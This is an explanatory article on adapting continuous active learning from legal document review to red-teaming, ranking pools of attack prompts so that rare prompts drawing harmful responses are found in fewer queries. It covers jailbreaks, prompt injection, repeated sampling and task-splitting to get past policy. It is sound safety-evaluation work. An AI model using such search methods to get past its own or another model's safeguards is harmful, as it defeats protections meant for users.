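# Continuous active learning for finding rare failures in AI red-teaming

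## What counts as a harm found per query?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to learn how it fails. The term comes from the military, where a red team imitated the enemy's tactics, and later spread to computer security and business. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) defines red-teaming for generative AI as a method for uncovering potential harms by deliberately provoking failures through adversarial attacks or prompts. People can write such prompts by hand, but no team can cover every topic of interest that way, so some companies also use tools that generate attacks in bulk. A team with such a tool can soon have far more prompts than it can run and check. If the model is well defended, very few of them will produce anything harmful.

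Document reviewers face a similar problem. A lawyer may have to search a million emails for the few thousand that bear on a case, and can only tell which ones do by reading them. Continuous active learning (CAL) is a search method developed in legal and medical review. It labels the top-ranked items, retrains a ranking model on all the labels so far, re-ranks the remaining items and repeats. Whether it would help red-teamers depends on what they count as a find and how much effort each find takes.

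### A pool, a target and a judge

An attack prompt is an input that a person or program writes to make a model produce a harmful answer. The search chooses attack prompts from a fixed set called the pool. In each query, the tester sends one prompt to the target model (the model under test) and gets one response. A judge then labels the response harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a small model trained for that one decision) or a large language model with written instructions.

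Red-teaming studies were already using this arrangement in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model wrote 500,000 questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 paid workers produced 38,961 attacks in open conversation.

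Failure rates on current models can be much lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of queries in an automated test of indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while it works. The model therefore failed on about one query in 480.

The target of a red-teaming test includes the settings around the model as well as the model itself. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of single-turn harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product places before the user's words). On the company's consumer site, with a system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. The harmful share fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of eleven, with no change to the underlying model. A failure rate therefore applies only to the set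 of prompts and the target configuration used to measure it.

Testers could skip the pool and sample ordinary conversations instead. OpenAI also does this, by replaying past conversations with a new model before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the method's lower limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages and says that red-teaming remains necessary for anything rarer. Testers find more failures per query in a pool of attack prompts than in everyday traffic, but the share of failures in the pool doesn't measure how often users will meet one.

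### What a query costs

Testers pay in three units: target calls, judge calls and human labels.

A target call uses computing time or incurs a fee. The bill grows when the target is an agent, a model that takes several steps with tools before it finishes. In *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents, one training stage of a comparison attacker made 28,800 target calls and took 26 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. Large developers spend on another scale. OpenAI put more than 700,000 GPU-hours into an automated search for universal jailbreaks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). (A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's training to refuse, and a universal one works across many requests.)

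Judge calls are easy to overlook, but they can cost more than everything else combined. Two runs of *AutoRISE* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, cost $115.85 in fees. Three judge models scored every sample, and judging accounted for between 54% and 72% of the spending.

Of the three, human labels cost the most per item. *AutoRed* (2025), which presents a generator of attack prompts, reports that checking 7,000 items by hand was too expensive. Three experts instead labelled 200 of them and 200 from a rival dataset, and the researchers used those labels to decide whether they could trust an automatic judge with the rest. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 to conduct and rate five conversations. At that rate, 50,000 conversations would cost $75,000 to $95,000, excluding the cost of checking the ratings.

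Counting in queries treats the target call and the judge call as one unit, which is reasonable as long as every response gets the same judging. Human labels need to be budgeted separately, because a team has few of them and may use them for something other than the search, such as checking the judge.

### Measuring a search

Suppose a pool holds 20 prompts, of which 4 would draw a harmful answer. A tester orders them and runs the first five. A hit is a prompt with at least one response that the judge labels harmful. The tester gets three hits, from the first, third and fourth prompts.

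| Term | Meaning | In this search |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of prompts in the pool that would be hits if the tester tried all of them | 4 of 20, or 20% |
| Recall | Share of all the pool's hits that the search has found so far | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Precision | Share of the selected prompts that are truly harmful | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Lift | Hit rate among selected prompts divided by the hit rate under random selection | 60% ÷ 20%, or 3 |

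Every measure except prevalence changes as the search goes on. After one query, this tester had a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. If the fourth hit comes at query 12, recall reaches 100%, but precision has dropped to 33% and lift to 1.7. Running the whole pool always gives a lift of exactly 1, however good the order was. A lift figure therefore means little without the number of queries.

The gain curve plots recall, or the number of hits, against queries made throughout the search. In the small pool it climbs to 75% by query 4, stays flat through query 11 and reaches 100% at query 12. A random order gives, on average, a straight line from zero to 100% at query 20. A good order helps most early in the search, where its curve lies well above that line. The flat stretch is awkward because by query 11 the tester has seen seven misses in a row and cannot tell whether a hit remains.

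### Responses, prompts and kinds

"Harms found" can mean three different things, and a search that does well on one may do badly on another.

Each harmful response can count as one harm, so a prompt that works every time yields 100 harms if it is sent 100 times. OpenAI uses this kind of count when it divides successful attacks by the total number of queries to the defending model.

A "harm found" can mean a hit, which is a prompt that can produce a harmful response. Each prompt then counts once, whether it succeeded once or 100 times. This is the natural unit for a search through a pool, and recall, prevalence and the gain curve all use it here.

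A "harm found" can also mean a kind of harm, which is a group of hits that share the same underlying weakness or type of harmful content. Developers who want to repair a model care most about this count, since one fix may deal with a whole group. Perez and colleagues trained a question-writing model to provoke offensive replies from a chatbot. Its success rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. The trained model got more than ten times as many hits per query, but most of them came from variations on one question.

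Published attack success rates do not correspond exactly to any of these. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a rate is normally the fraction of goals achieved, where a goal is a basic harmful request, such as a request for help with a phishing site. Many attack prompts may serve one goal, and the rate depends on how many the tester may try. In one comparison they found, a method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while its rival had one.

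Each item in the pool is also a single exchange, but harm can be spread across several. An outside firm tested Claude Fable 5.1 for roughly 74 hours with over 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed these and found that in ten of them the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that its policy allows individually. A judge who sees one response at a time would have labelled those pieces harmless, and they are not hits by the definitions above.

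### How many tries does a prompt get?

A language model normally picks each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can draw a refusal now and a harmful answer an hour later. If a prompt draws a harmful response with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then the chance that all n tries come back harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching the prompt at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

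When p = 0.01, five tries catch the prompt 4.9% of the time. 150 tries catch it 78% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it takes 299 tries. The formula applies when the tester resends the same prompt in a fresh conversation each time, but not when an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal, because p then changes from one try to the next.

Repeating a request turns up failures that a single pass misses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, on Llama 2-7B, a small, older open model. In the paper's main benchmark, none of these requests succeeded. With 100 responses to each, a language model acting as judge found at least one success for 25 of the 50. A cruder judge, which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, found at least one for all 50. Some of the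 responses were incoherent or off topic, so part of that second figure is judge error rather than harm.

The average failure rate does not determine how many prompts are hits. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings of the model's randomness. The share of responses that succeeded stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness. Two imaginary pools of 100 prompts show how this can happen. In the first, 20 prompts always succeed and 80 never do. In the second, every prompt succeeds one time in five. Both average 20% harmful responses, but after 49 tries the first pool has 20 hits and the second almost certainly has 100.

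The definition of a "hit" is therefore incomplete without the number of tries, which developers increasingly report. OpenAI gives a worst-case score under which the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. For 1,810 prompt-injection attacks from the testing firm Gray Swan, it estimates an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. A uniform chance of 0.6% per try would produce that number, but so would a small group of scenarios that fail every time among many that never fail. Finding the failures would take many repeats of each prompt in the first case, but only one try per prompt in the second.

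### The example pool

The example used throughout is a red team with a pool of 50,000 attack prompts, 100 of which are hits. Prevalence is 0.2%, close to the per-query failure rate in OpenAI's injection test, though that test counted responses rather than prompts. The example assumes that a hit draws a harmful answer every time the team tries it and that the other 49,900 prompts never do, so one query is enough to label each prompt.

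Giving each prompt a fixed label is a simplification that makes the search look easier. If each of the 100 hits succeeded only one time in a hundred, a single pass through all 50,000 prompts would find one of them on average. To have a 95% chance of detecting any given hit, a team would have to send every prompt 299 times, which would take almost 15 million queries. Fixed labels let us analyze the search without also accounting for repeated tries, and they suit a team that sends each prompt once and works with the response it gets.

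Suppose the team wants 80 of the 100 hits, a recall of 80%. If it has no idea which prompts are promising, it runs them in random order. The 100 hits divide the other prompts into 101 stretches (one before the first hit, one after the last and 99 between), and in a random order all the stretches have the same average length. The 80th hit therefore arrives, on average, at query 80 × 50,001 ÷ 101, or about 39,600. If the team stopped there, it would have fewer than 80 hits nearly half the time. To be 95% sure of having 80, it must run about 43,000 prompts. Random order finds one hit per 500 queries on average, and these two query counts are the baseline that a better method has to beat.

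An advantage of running a pool of prompts in random order is that a team that has run 80% of the pool can expect to have found 80% of the hits, even if it doesn't know how many there are. This isn't true when the team uses a ranker, a model that scores untried prompts by how likely they are to be hits. If the ranker works, most of the hits come early, so the share of the pool covered no longer indicates the share of hits found. The team may have found 80 of 100 hits after a fraction of the queries without knowing that the total is 100. It needs another way to decide when to stop, and one that comes with a guarantee generally requires extra queries.

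Whether CAL finds more harms per query thus depends on whether its ordering brings hits forward and whether the stopping rule uses fewer queries than the ordering saves. Red-teaming researchers have begun to study the ordering. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) examines which attack from a fixed library evaluators should try next when attempts are limited, and it counts the scheduler's own overhead. The stopping rule can cancel the gain from a good ordering. Suppose a ranker reached the 80th hit at query 10,000, which is 33,000 queries sooner than a random order would need for a 95% chance of reaching it. A stopping rule that used 15,000 further queries to confirm the result would leave a saving of 18,000, while one that used 33,000 would leave no saving over random order.

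## How does continuous active learning work in document review?

CAL was developed for searches that aim to find nearly every relevant document. In a lawsuit, each side can ask the other for documents on a given subject, and the other side must make a reasonable search and hand over what it finds. Medical researchers do a similar search when they write a systematic review, which gathers the existing studies on one question. Bron, Greijn and colleagues give typical numbers in *Combining Large Language Model Classifications and Active Learning for Improved Technology-Assisted Review*: a broad keyword search returns 10,000 records, the reviewers keep 180 after reading titles and abstracts, and 50 remain after a full reading.

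O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues estimate in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* that a person reviewing 300 documents a day, with no days off, would need nine years to review one million. Systematic reviews can take more than 1,000 hours, according to *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI*.

### A search that seemed nearly complete

In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested the obvious shortcut, keyword searching, on just under 40,000 documents that a company's lawyers needed for a large lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case searched the full text and kept revising each search until the lawyer who wrote the request stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

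Blair and Maron then took random samples from parts of the collection that the searches had missed but that looked rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Recall averaged 20% over the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored. That figure is a maximum, because the unsampled parts could contain more relevant documents.

Average precision was 79%, which helps explain the lawyers' confidence. They saw only what the searches returned, and most of it was relevant. The searches missed so much because nobody could foresee all the words that relevant documents would use. A red team with a high hit rate could also overestimate the share of failures it has found.

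Software that learns from reviewers' labels, which lawyers call technology-assisted review (TAR), removes the need to guess every search term in advance. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that courts have accepted TAR for over a decade because people can measure its reliability. The set of documents is fixed, reviewers can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard a review must meet is a rate. With attack prompts, establishing the right answers depends on a trustworthy judge.

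### When the training stops

A program can rank documents once, based on the wording of the request, or re-rank the unread ones as reviewers label more documents. *Neural Rankers for Effective Screening Prioritisation in Medical Systematic Review Literature Search* (2022) points out that a review can do both, starting with a one-off ranking and then updating it.

Two older forms of TAR learn from labels but stop learning before the main review. In simple passive learning, the ranker plays no part in choosing its training documents, which usually come from a random sample. In simple active learning, the program chooses them by uncertainty sampling, which selects the documents whose classification is least certain. Under either method, the team trains the ranker until they judge it good enough, then ranks the collection one last time and reads down the list to a cut-off. The labels from that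 final reading don't change the order.

In CAL, reviewers read the top-ranked documents from the start, with no separate training stage, and every label they give affects what they read next.

### AutoTAR step by step

Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer, named CAL and tested it against the older methods in 2014. Their 2015 paper, *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describes AutoTAR, a version that needs no tuning for a new topic or collection. Researchers still use AutoTAR as a baseline for new methods.

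1. The reviewer supplies one relevant document, called the seed. A description of the topic will do, and the program treats it as a document labelled relevant.
2. The program draws 100 unread documents at random and provisionally labels them not relevant.
3. It trains a classifier on the seed, the 100 provisional examples and every label that the reviewer has given so far.
4. It discards the 100 provisional labels.
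5. It scores the unread documents and presents the highest-scoring batch. The first batch holds one document.
6. The reviewer labels each document in the batch relevant or not relevant.
7. The program adds these labels to the training set and enlarges the next batch by 10%, rounded up to a whole document.
8. Steps 2 to 7 repeat until the reviewer has found enough.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the relevant and non-relevant examples. It scores a new document by which side of the boundary the document falls on and how far from the boundary it is. The program represents each document as a list of word weights, and a word gets more weight if it is frequent in the document but rare in the collection.

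With a seed, the reviewer doesn't have to search at random for a first relevant example, which is slow when relevant documents are rare. For a request about a type of commodity deal, the whole seed was "engagement in structured commodity transactions known as prepay transactions".

A classifier needs non-relevant examples as well as relevant ones to learn a boundary, and the provisional labels supply them without anyone having to read random documents. When relevant documents are rare, the program can safely label a random sample as non-relevant. At a prevalence of 0.2%, 100 random documents contain no relevant one about 82% of the time. If one does slip in, it affects only one round, because the program draws a fresh sample for the next. Cormack and Grossman also tried 1,000 provisional examples, which seemed to make the results worse. They suspected that the smaller sample's randomness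 helps the search reach different aspects of a topic.

Growing batches are a compromise between learning quickly and saving computing time. Retraining after every label would update the ranking immediately, but would require re-scoring the collection for every document read. For a collection of 50,000 documents, the AutoTAR schedule trains 31 classifiers to choose the first 990 and 40 more to choose the other 49,010. Retraining is therefore most frequent early, when a few new labels can change the ranking a lot.

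Newer tools retrain more often. *ASReview LAB v.2* (de Bruin, Lombaers and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source screening program that can start retraining whenever a label arrives and a processor is free. Reviewers keep working from the old ranking until the new one is ready. *The AI risk repository*, a database of risks from AI, used ASReview to screen its literature.

### Why read the likeliest documents first?

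Relevant documents tend to resemble one another. One request in the 2014 tests was for emails about fantasy football, and such emails share team names, player names and betting terms. Once a reviewer has labelled a few of them, the ranker can move similar emails up the list. A "not relevant" label also helps the ranker move similar documents down.

Uncertainty sampling suits a team that wants an accurate classifier for later use, because labeling borderline examples helps locate the boundary between relevant and irrelevant documents. CAL uses each classifier only to pick the next batch, so its accuracy on documents further down the list matters little. The reviewer wants relevant documents, and reading the most likely ones finds them and also produces training labels. A borderline document may improve the classifier more, but it is less likely to be relevant.

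Cormack and Grossman cite a comparison by Lewis and Gale, who concluded that uncertainty sampling generally works better when relevant documents are common, and that choosing the documents most likely to be relevant works well when relevant documents are rare. CAL chooses the likeliest documents, so this finding favours it for rare failures in a red-teaming pool, provided that the failures resemble one another.

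Critics of non-random training worried that it would bias the ranker towards documents like the first examples, so that the search would miss whole classes of relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman replied in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* that a random sample can have blind spots too. They imagined a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, in which 1% of each is relevant. A random training set of 1,100 would include about 100 spreadsheets. On average one of those would be relevant, but there is a 37% chance that none would be, and the ranker might then treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant. They found it hard to imagine such a bias lasting through a CAL review, where training continues as the easily found documents run out. This argument is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it because it measured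 only overall recall.

### The 2014 comparison

The experiment covered eight review tasks. Four used public requests and a collection of Enron documents from a research competition, and four came from real legal matters. Cormack and Grossman simulated the reviewer with a program that looked up the label a person had given each document earlier. CAL and simple active learning started from the same 1,000 documents found by keyword search, while simple passive learning trained on random documents. All three used the same classifier and worked in batches of 1,000.

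Cormack and Grossman measured how many documents a reviewer had to read, including training documents, to reach 75% recall. They gave the two older methods a large advantage by choosing, in hindsight, the training-set size that minimized this number.

| Task | Documents in collection | Prevalence | CAL | Simple active learning, best case | Simple passive learning, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
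| 201 | 723,537 | 0.34% | 6,000 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
| 202 | 723,537 | 1.31% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| 203 | 723,537 | 0.25% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| 207 | 723,537 | 1.22% | 11,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
| A | 1,118,116 | 0.36% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| B | 409,277 | 1.52% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| C | 293,549 | 0.48% | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| D | 405,796 | 3.92% | 18,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |

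Passive learning needed between 1.75 and 16.5 times as much reading as CAL. The gap was widest in the three tasks with the lowest prevalence, where a random training set contains very few relevant examples. In Task 203, which is closest in prevalence to the example pool of attack prompts, CAL reached 75% recall after reading less than 1% of the collection, a lift of about 90.

CAL's advantage over simple active learning was much smaller. When training stopped at the best point, simple active learning tied with CAL on two tasks and needed at most 2,000 more documents on the others. Real teams can't count on stopping at that point, and a mistake can add many documents to the review. On task A, the total was 12,000 documents if training stopped after 8,000 labels, 42,000 if it stopped after 5,000, and 210,000 if it stopped after 2,000. Much of CAL's practical benefit is that teams don't have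 to choose when to stop training.

CAL also needs a suitable set of documents to start from. When Cormack and Grossman started it with 1,000 random documents instead of keyword results, it performed about the same or slightly worse on most tasks. On task 203, the random set contained only two relevant documents, and CAL needed 637,000 documents to reach 75% recall, whereas reading in random order would have taken about 543,000. AutoTAR's single-seed design is partly a response to this failure.

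Even in the successful runs, relevant documents became noticeably harder to find at about 70% recall, and the gain curve was nearly flat between 80% and 100%. A team that wants 80% of the hits in its pool will therefore have to review more items for each additional hit as it nears that target.

### Where AutoTAR improved and where it failed

On the four public tasks, AutoTAR with a topic description as the seed needed 9% to 35% fewer documents than CAL to reach 75% recall. The largest reduction was on task 201, from 3,400 documents to 2,200. CAL's totals were lower than in 2014 because Cormack and Grossman had switched to word weights for both methods. At very high recall, the two methods were indistinguishable.

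A topic description, the top result of a keyword search and a randomly chosen relevant document worked about equally well as seeds. Chance differences between runs were larger than any consistent difference between the three.

Cormack and Grossman also ran AutoTAR on 103 subject categories in a collection of 804,401 Reuters news stories. It matched or beat CAL at almost every level of recall on nearly every subject. On one of the real legal matters, however, AutoTAR fell behind CAL for part of the search before catching up. They couldn't inspect the documents to learn why, but only 31% of the documents the original reviewer had labelled relevant were truly relevant. AutoTAR may therefore have been finding documents that the reviewer, rather than the final authority, would consider relevant.

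The worst failures came in two further sets of 50 topics each, where AutoTAR was compared with people who had searched by hand or with other software. It did better on the large majority of topics but found almost nothing on a few. On those, it generally found no more than a handful of relevant documents beyond the seed, which left few examples for training the ranker. Cormack and Grossman argue that a reviewer would notice such a failure quickly and could restart with another seed.

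This weakness matters for rare failures because pools with similar prevalence can hold very different numbers of relevant items. Task 203 had a prevalence of only 0.25%, but its large collection held 1,826 relevant documents. The smallest of the eight tasks had 1,170. The example pool has almost the same prevalence as Task 203 but only 100 hits, and if those hits are of many unrelated kinds, the ranker may have only a few examples of each to learn from.

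### Barristers in an Irish lawsuit

O'Halloran and colleagues had working lawyers use two review tools. Unlike simulated reviewers, lawyers can tire or change their minds. In a dispute over the failure of an insurance company, ten barristers working in five pairs searched 169,000 documents for material on ten broad requests. The pairs reviewed every request twice, once with CAL and once with a leading commercial provider's tool, using CAL first for half of the requests. Each review was meant to end when fewer than 5% of the documents in three consecutive batches of 200 were relevant.

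The commercial tool also retrained as the review went on, but it filled only 70% of its queue with top-ranked documents. Another 20% had middling scores, and 10% were chosen at random. The provider intended this mix to give the ranker more varied examples.

CAL had higher precision on all ten requests. An independent reviewer checked samples to estimate recall for six of them, and CAL had higher recall on all six, with gaps ranging from 56% against 54% to 78% against 24%. The average cost of finding a relevant document with CAL was 44% of the cost with the other tool.

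These results support reading from the top of the list, but they don't isolate its effect. The two tools used different classifiers and represented text differently, so the mixed queue may explain only part of the difference. Cormack and Grossman also co-wrote the study. The lawsuit settled before the barristers had finished, which cut short three of the CAL reviews and one with the commercial tool.

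Relevant documents were also far more common than failures in the example pool. Multiplying the number of documents read by the precision gives roughly 1,500 to 28,500 relevant documents found per request in the CAL reviews, or about 0.9% to 17% of the collection.

### Adding language models

Given instructions, a large language model can decide whether a document is relevant without training labels from reviewers. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of this approach with an active-learning review of 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the language-model tool found 88% of the relevant documents and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while a team of 24 using active learning found 64% in 1,123 hours. The team's own quality check had put its recall at 100%. Blair and Maron's lawyers had also overestimated their recall.

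In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyzed the data and objected that the two percentages measured different things. The active-learning figure included only relevant documents that a junior reviewer had also marked relevant. Those reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no ordering of the documents could have raised recall much above 64%. When Cormack and Grossman applied the junior reviewers' judgments to the language model's selections too, its recall fell to 59.5%. Without those judgments, active learning had found 97.2% of the relevant documents, though reviewers had read over 34,000 documents to reach that level.

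Cormack and Grossman also tested a relative of CAL that trains on a sample of 2,000 labels and then classifies the rest, and it roughly matched the language model. They have an obvious interest in CAL's reputation, and the data come from a single case, but their objection to the headline comparison is sound. The language model still saved a large amount of lawyers' time, although they could not obtain the tool's price.

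Evidence from systematic reviews is less favourable to replacing human reviewers with language models. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) tested eight new models on an existing benchmark and concluded that they were not yet ready to replace human screeners and that the more expensive models offered very little extra benefit.

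Language models can also represent the text while a person keeps labelling. ASReview can replace word weights with embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a neural network that place texts with similar meanings close together. De Bruin and colleagues compared these options on 24 systematic-review datasets, using a loss score where lower is better. Word weights scored 0.0623, and two embedding models scored 0.0610 and 0.0640. The team kept word weights as the default.

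A larger gain came from giving CAL a language model's answers as hints. Bron and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, whether each of 4,836 records met four criteria for a review of research on post-traumatic stress. Of these, 183 were relevant. Their method first runs AutoTAR only on records that the language model would include. After 25 irrelevant records in a row, it extends the search to the whole collection and trains more classifiers, some of which predict when the language model's answers can be trusted.

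On its own, the language model flagged 1,295 records and found 91% of the relevant ones. After the same amount of human reading, AutoTAR found 96.5% and the combination found 96.7%. But based on the savings that Bron and colleagues report, a reviewer would reach 95% recall after reading about 700 records with the combination, compared with about 1,140 with AutoTAR alone. Saving those 440 readings required the language model to answer more than 19,000 questions, which the study's measure of effort doesn't include.

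## How would the method choose the next attack prompt?

Attack prompts can go through nearly the same loop as documents. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a version that searches a fixed pool, which in one case held a million prompts, on a budget of thousands of queries. For the example pool of 50,000 prompts, the loop would run as follows.

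1. The team turns every prompt into an embedding. It does this only once.
2. The team supplies a seed, which is at least one hit for the ranker to learn from.
3. The ranker trains on the embeddings and labels of all the prompts tried so far.
4. The ranker scores every untried prompt.
5. A selection rule uses the scores to pick the next batch.
6. The team sends each prompt in the batch to the target model and collects the responses.
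7. The judge labels each response.
8. The team adds the labels to the training set and returns to step 3, until the budget runs out or a stopping rule ends the search.

Lee and colleagues begin with random queries instead of a seed and stop when the budget runs out, so their method doesn't estimate recall. Their judge is a classifier that scores each exchange from −1 to 1, and any score above zero counts as harmful. The ranker trains on the score itself, so a nearly harmful response raises the predictions for similar prompts. The ranker is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untried prompt a predicted score and a standard deviation, which is larger for prompts unlike any already tried. Fitting time grows with the cube of the number of labels, so they fit the model to a well-spread subset of the labeled prompts.

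### The ranker has only the prompt

The ranker has to predict the target's behaviour from the attack prompt alone, because the judge labels the response, which doesn't exist until the team queries the target. In a document search, by contrast, the ranker can train on the words that make a document relevant.

A prompt's wording gives only partial evidence of how the judge will score the exchange. Lee and colleagues found that the correlation between a prompt's offensiveness and the judge's score for the exchange it produced ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 across four pools, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of that correlation may come from the prompt itself, because the judge read it together with the reply. Lee and colleagues added the prompt's offensiveness score to the embedding as a feature.

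On models with more safety training, alarming words may even predict refusals instead of failures. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models. On Llama 3.1 8B, requests with words such as "hack" or "bomb" drew slightly more consistent verdicts, which Larsen attributes to confident refusals. The correlation was only 0.18, but it suggests that the same word may predict a hit on one target and a refusal on another, which is a reason to retrain on the current target's labels instead of relying on a fixed ordering.

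Labels also vary between tries of the same prompt, as the repeated requests to Llama 2-7B showed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same variation for 313 plain harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always chose its most probable next word, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer, but with randomness on, 74.0% drew at least one in 10,000 tries.

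A miss is therefore weaker evidence than a "not relevant" label on a document. Suppose the ranker gives a prompt a 30% chance of being a hit, and hits on this target draw a harmful response half the time. After one miss, the chance that the prompt is a hit falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18%. A second try would draw a harmful response about 9% of the time, so the team should resend the prompt only if no untried prompt is more likely to draw one. A ranker that treated the miss as final would also lower its scores for similar prompts too much. A Gaussian process can account for chance misses with a noise term, which limits how far one label can move its predictions.

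Larsen tried each request under 20 combinations of randomness setting and random seed, and the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Some verdicts changed even with the randomness turned off, partly because the judge was inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single try agreed with the verdict from repeated tries 98.7% of the time with the randomness off and 90.3% at the highest setting. However, the model consistently refused most of these requests, so high overall agreement doesn't mean that a single try is reliable for the few that sometimes succeed.

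Turning off the randomness makes labels more repeatable, but as the results from Angell and colleagues show, it can hide most of the prompts that would eventually succeed. A team that wants to find failures users could encounter should test with the settings users will have and accept noisier labels.

### Getting the first hit

Before the first hit, the ranker has only misses to train on and no basis for ranking one untried prompt above another, which is called the cold-start problem. A random search of the example pool needs 50,001 ÷ 101, or about 495, queries on average to reach its first hit, and one search in twenty would still have no hit after about 1,475.

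Experiments often leave out the work of finding the first example. In *TAR on Social Media*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) applied active learning from legal review to abusive comments. They started each simulated search with one abusive comment, to represent an example supplied by a moderator. A team that already has a working attack can start its search with that attack.

Otherwise, the method could use a written description of the harm as the seed, as Cormack and Grossman did with topics in AutoTAR. But a plain description of a harm resembles a plain harmful request, which a safety-trained model is likely to refuse. The ranker would start with prompts on the right subject, but they may not get past the model's training. A seed that also includes the style of a plausible jailbreak would give the ranker more information.

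A third source is past evaluations of earlier models, which *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses to give the ranker its starting predictions. If several older models have answered the same questions, their average score on each question gives an initial failure rate, and the covariance between questions shows which failures tend to occur together. For questions that no model has answered, the ranker can use embeddings to base its predictions on similar questions.

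Huang and colleagues tested the approach by searching two pools for reasoning questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash would get wrong. Two versions of their method needed 3 or 4 queries to find the first failure, while random choice needed 9.3 in one pool and 11.7 in the other. Failures were common in both pools, at 17.3% and 7.0% of randomly chosen questions, so a red team looking for rare failures can't use these results to estimate how many of its 495 queries the method would save.

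Data from the wrong models can also mislead the ranker. Huang and colleagues studied a related task, estimating a model's overall error rate, and found that poorly matched source models could make the estimate up to 100 times less accurate. They group models by past results and use data only from models in the target's group. If that group has fewer than three models, their method gives no estimate. In red-teaming, an earlier model's hits may also include many prompts that no longer work, because developers train new models to refuse attacks that worked on old ones.

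### Likeliest first or least certain first?

Let p(x) be the ranker's current estimate of the chance that prompt x is a hit. CAL chooses the untried prompt with the highest p(x). Uncertainty sampling chooses the one with the smallest value of

|p(x) − 1/2|.

These two rules can pick the same prompt when hits are rare, because if no prompt has a p(x) above 1/2, the least certain prompt is also the most likely hit. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that the rules performed similarly in categories that covered 1.69% and 0.19% of the comments. For personal attacks, which made up 13.44%, uncertainty sampling required clearly less review, counting both the training labels and a final ranked review.

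Likeliest-first and uncertainty sampling can still perform differently when the target is rare. In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) searched about 640,000 photographs for one category at a time. Each category made up 0.11% to 0.20% of the collection. After 2,000 labels, they had found an average of 74.5% of a category's photographs with the likeliest-first rule and 57.2% with uncertainty sampling.

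This is probably because photographs of one category closely resemble one another. Once the classifier recognizes them confidently, likeliest-first selects them, while uncertainty sampling keeps choosing borderline cases. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (2021) reports a similar pattern for text, where uncertainty sampling did worst in categories that were both rare and easy to classify. Likeliest-first therefore remains the better default for a red team. If the team's hits are hard to recognize, it probably loses little by using likeliest-first, because the two rules will often choose the same prompts.

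### Using the ranker's uncertainty

A Gaussian process gives each prompt a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ. Choosing the prompt with the highest μ would ignore σ. Expected improvement uses both. For prompt x it is

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)],

where E means the average over the scores the ranker considers possible, f(x) is the score the judge would give, and f⁺ is normally the best score so far. Engineers use this rule to find the single best design, which is a different goal from finding many hits. Once a red team had a response that scored 0.9, a prompt that would score 0.5 would count as no improvement, even though it was a hit.

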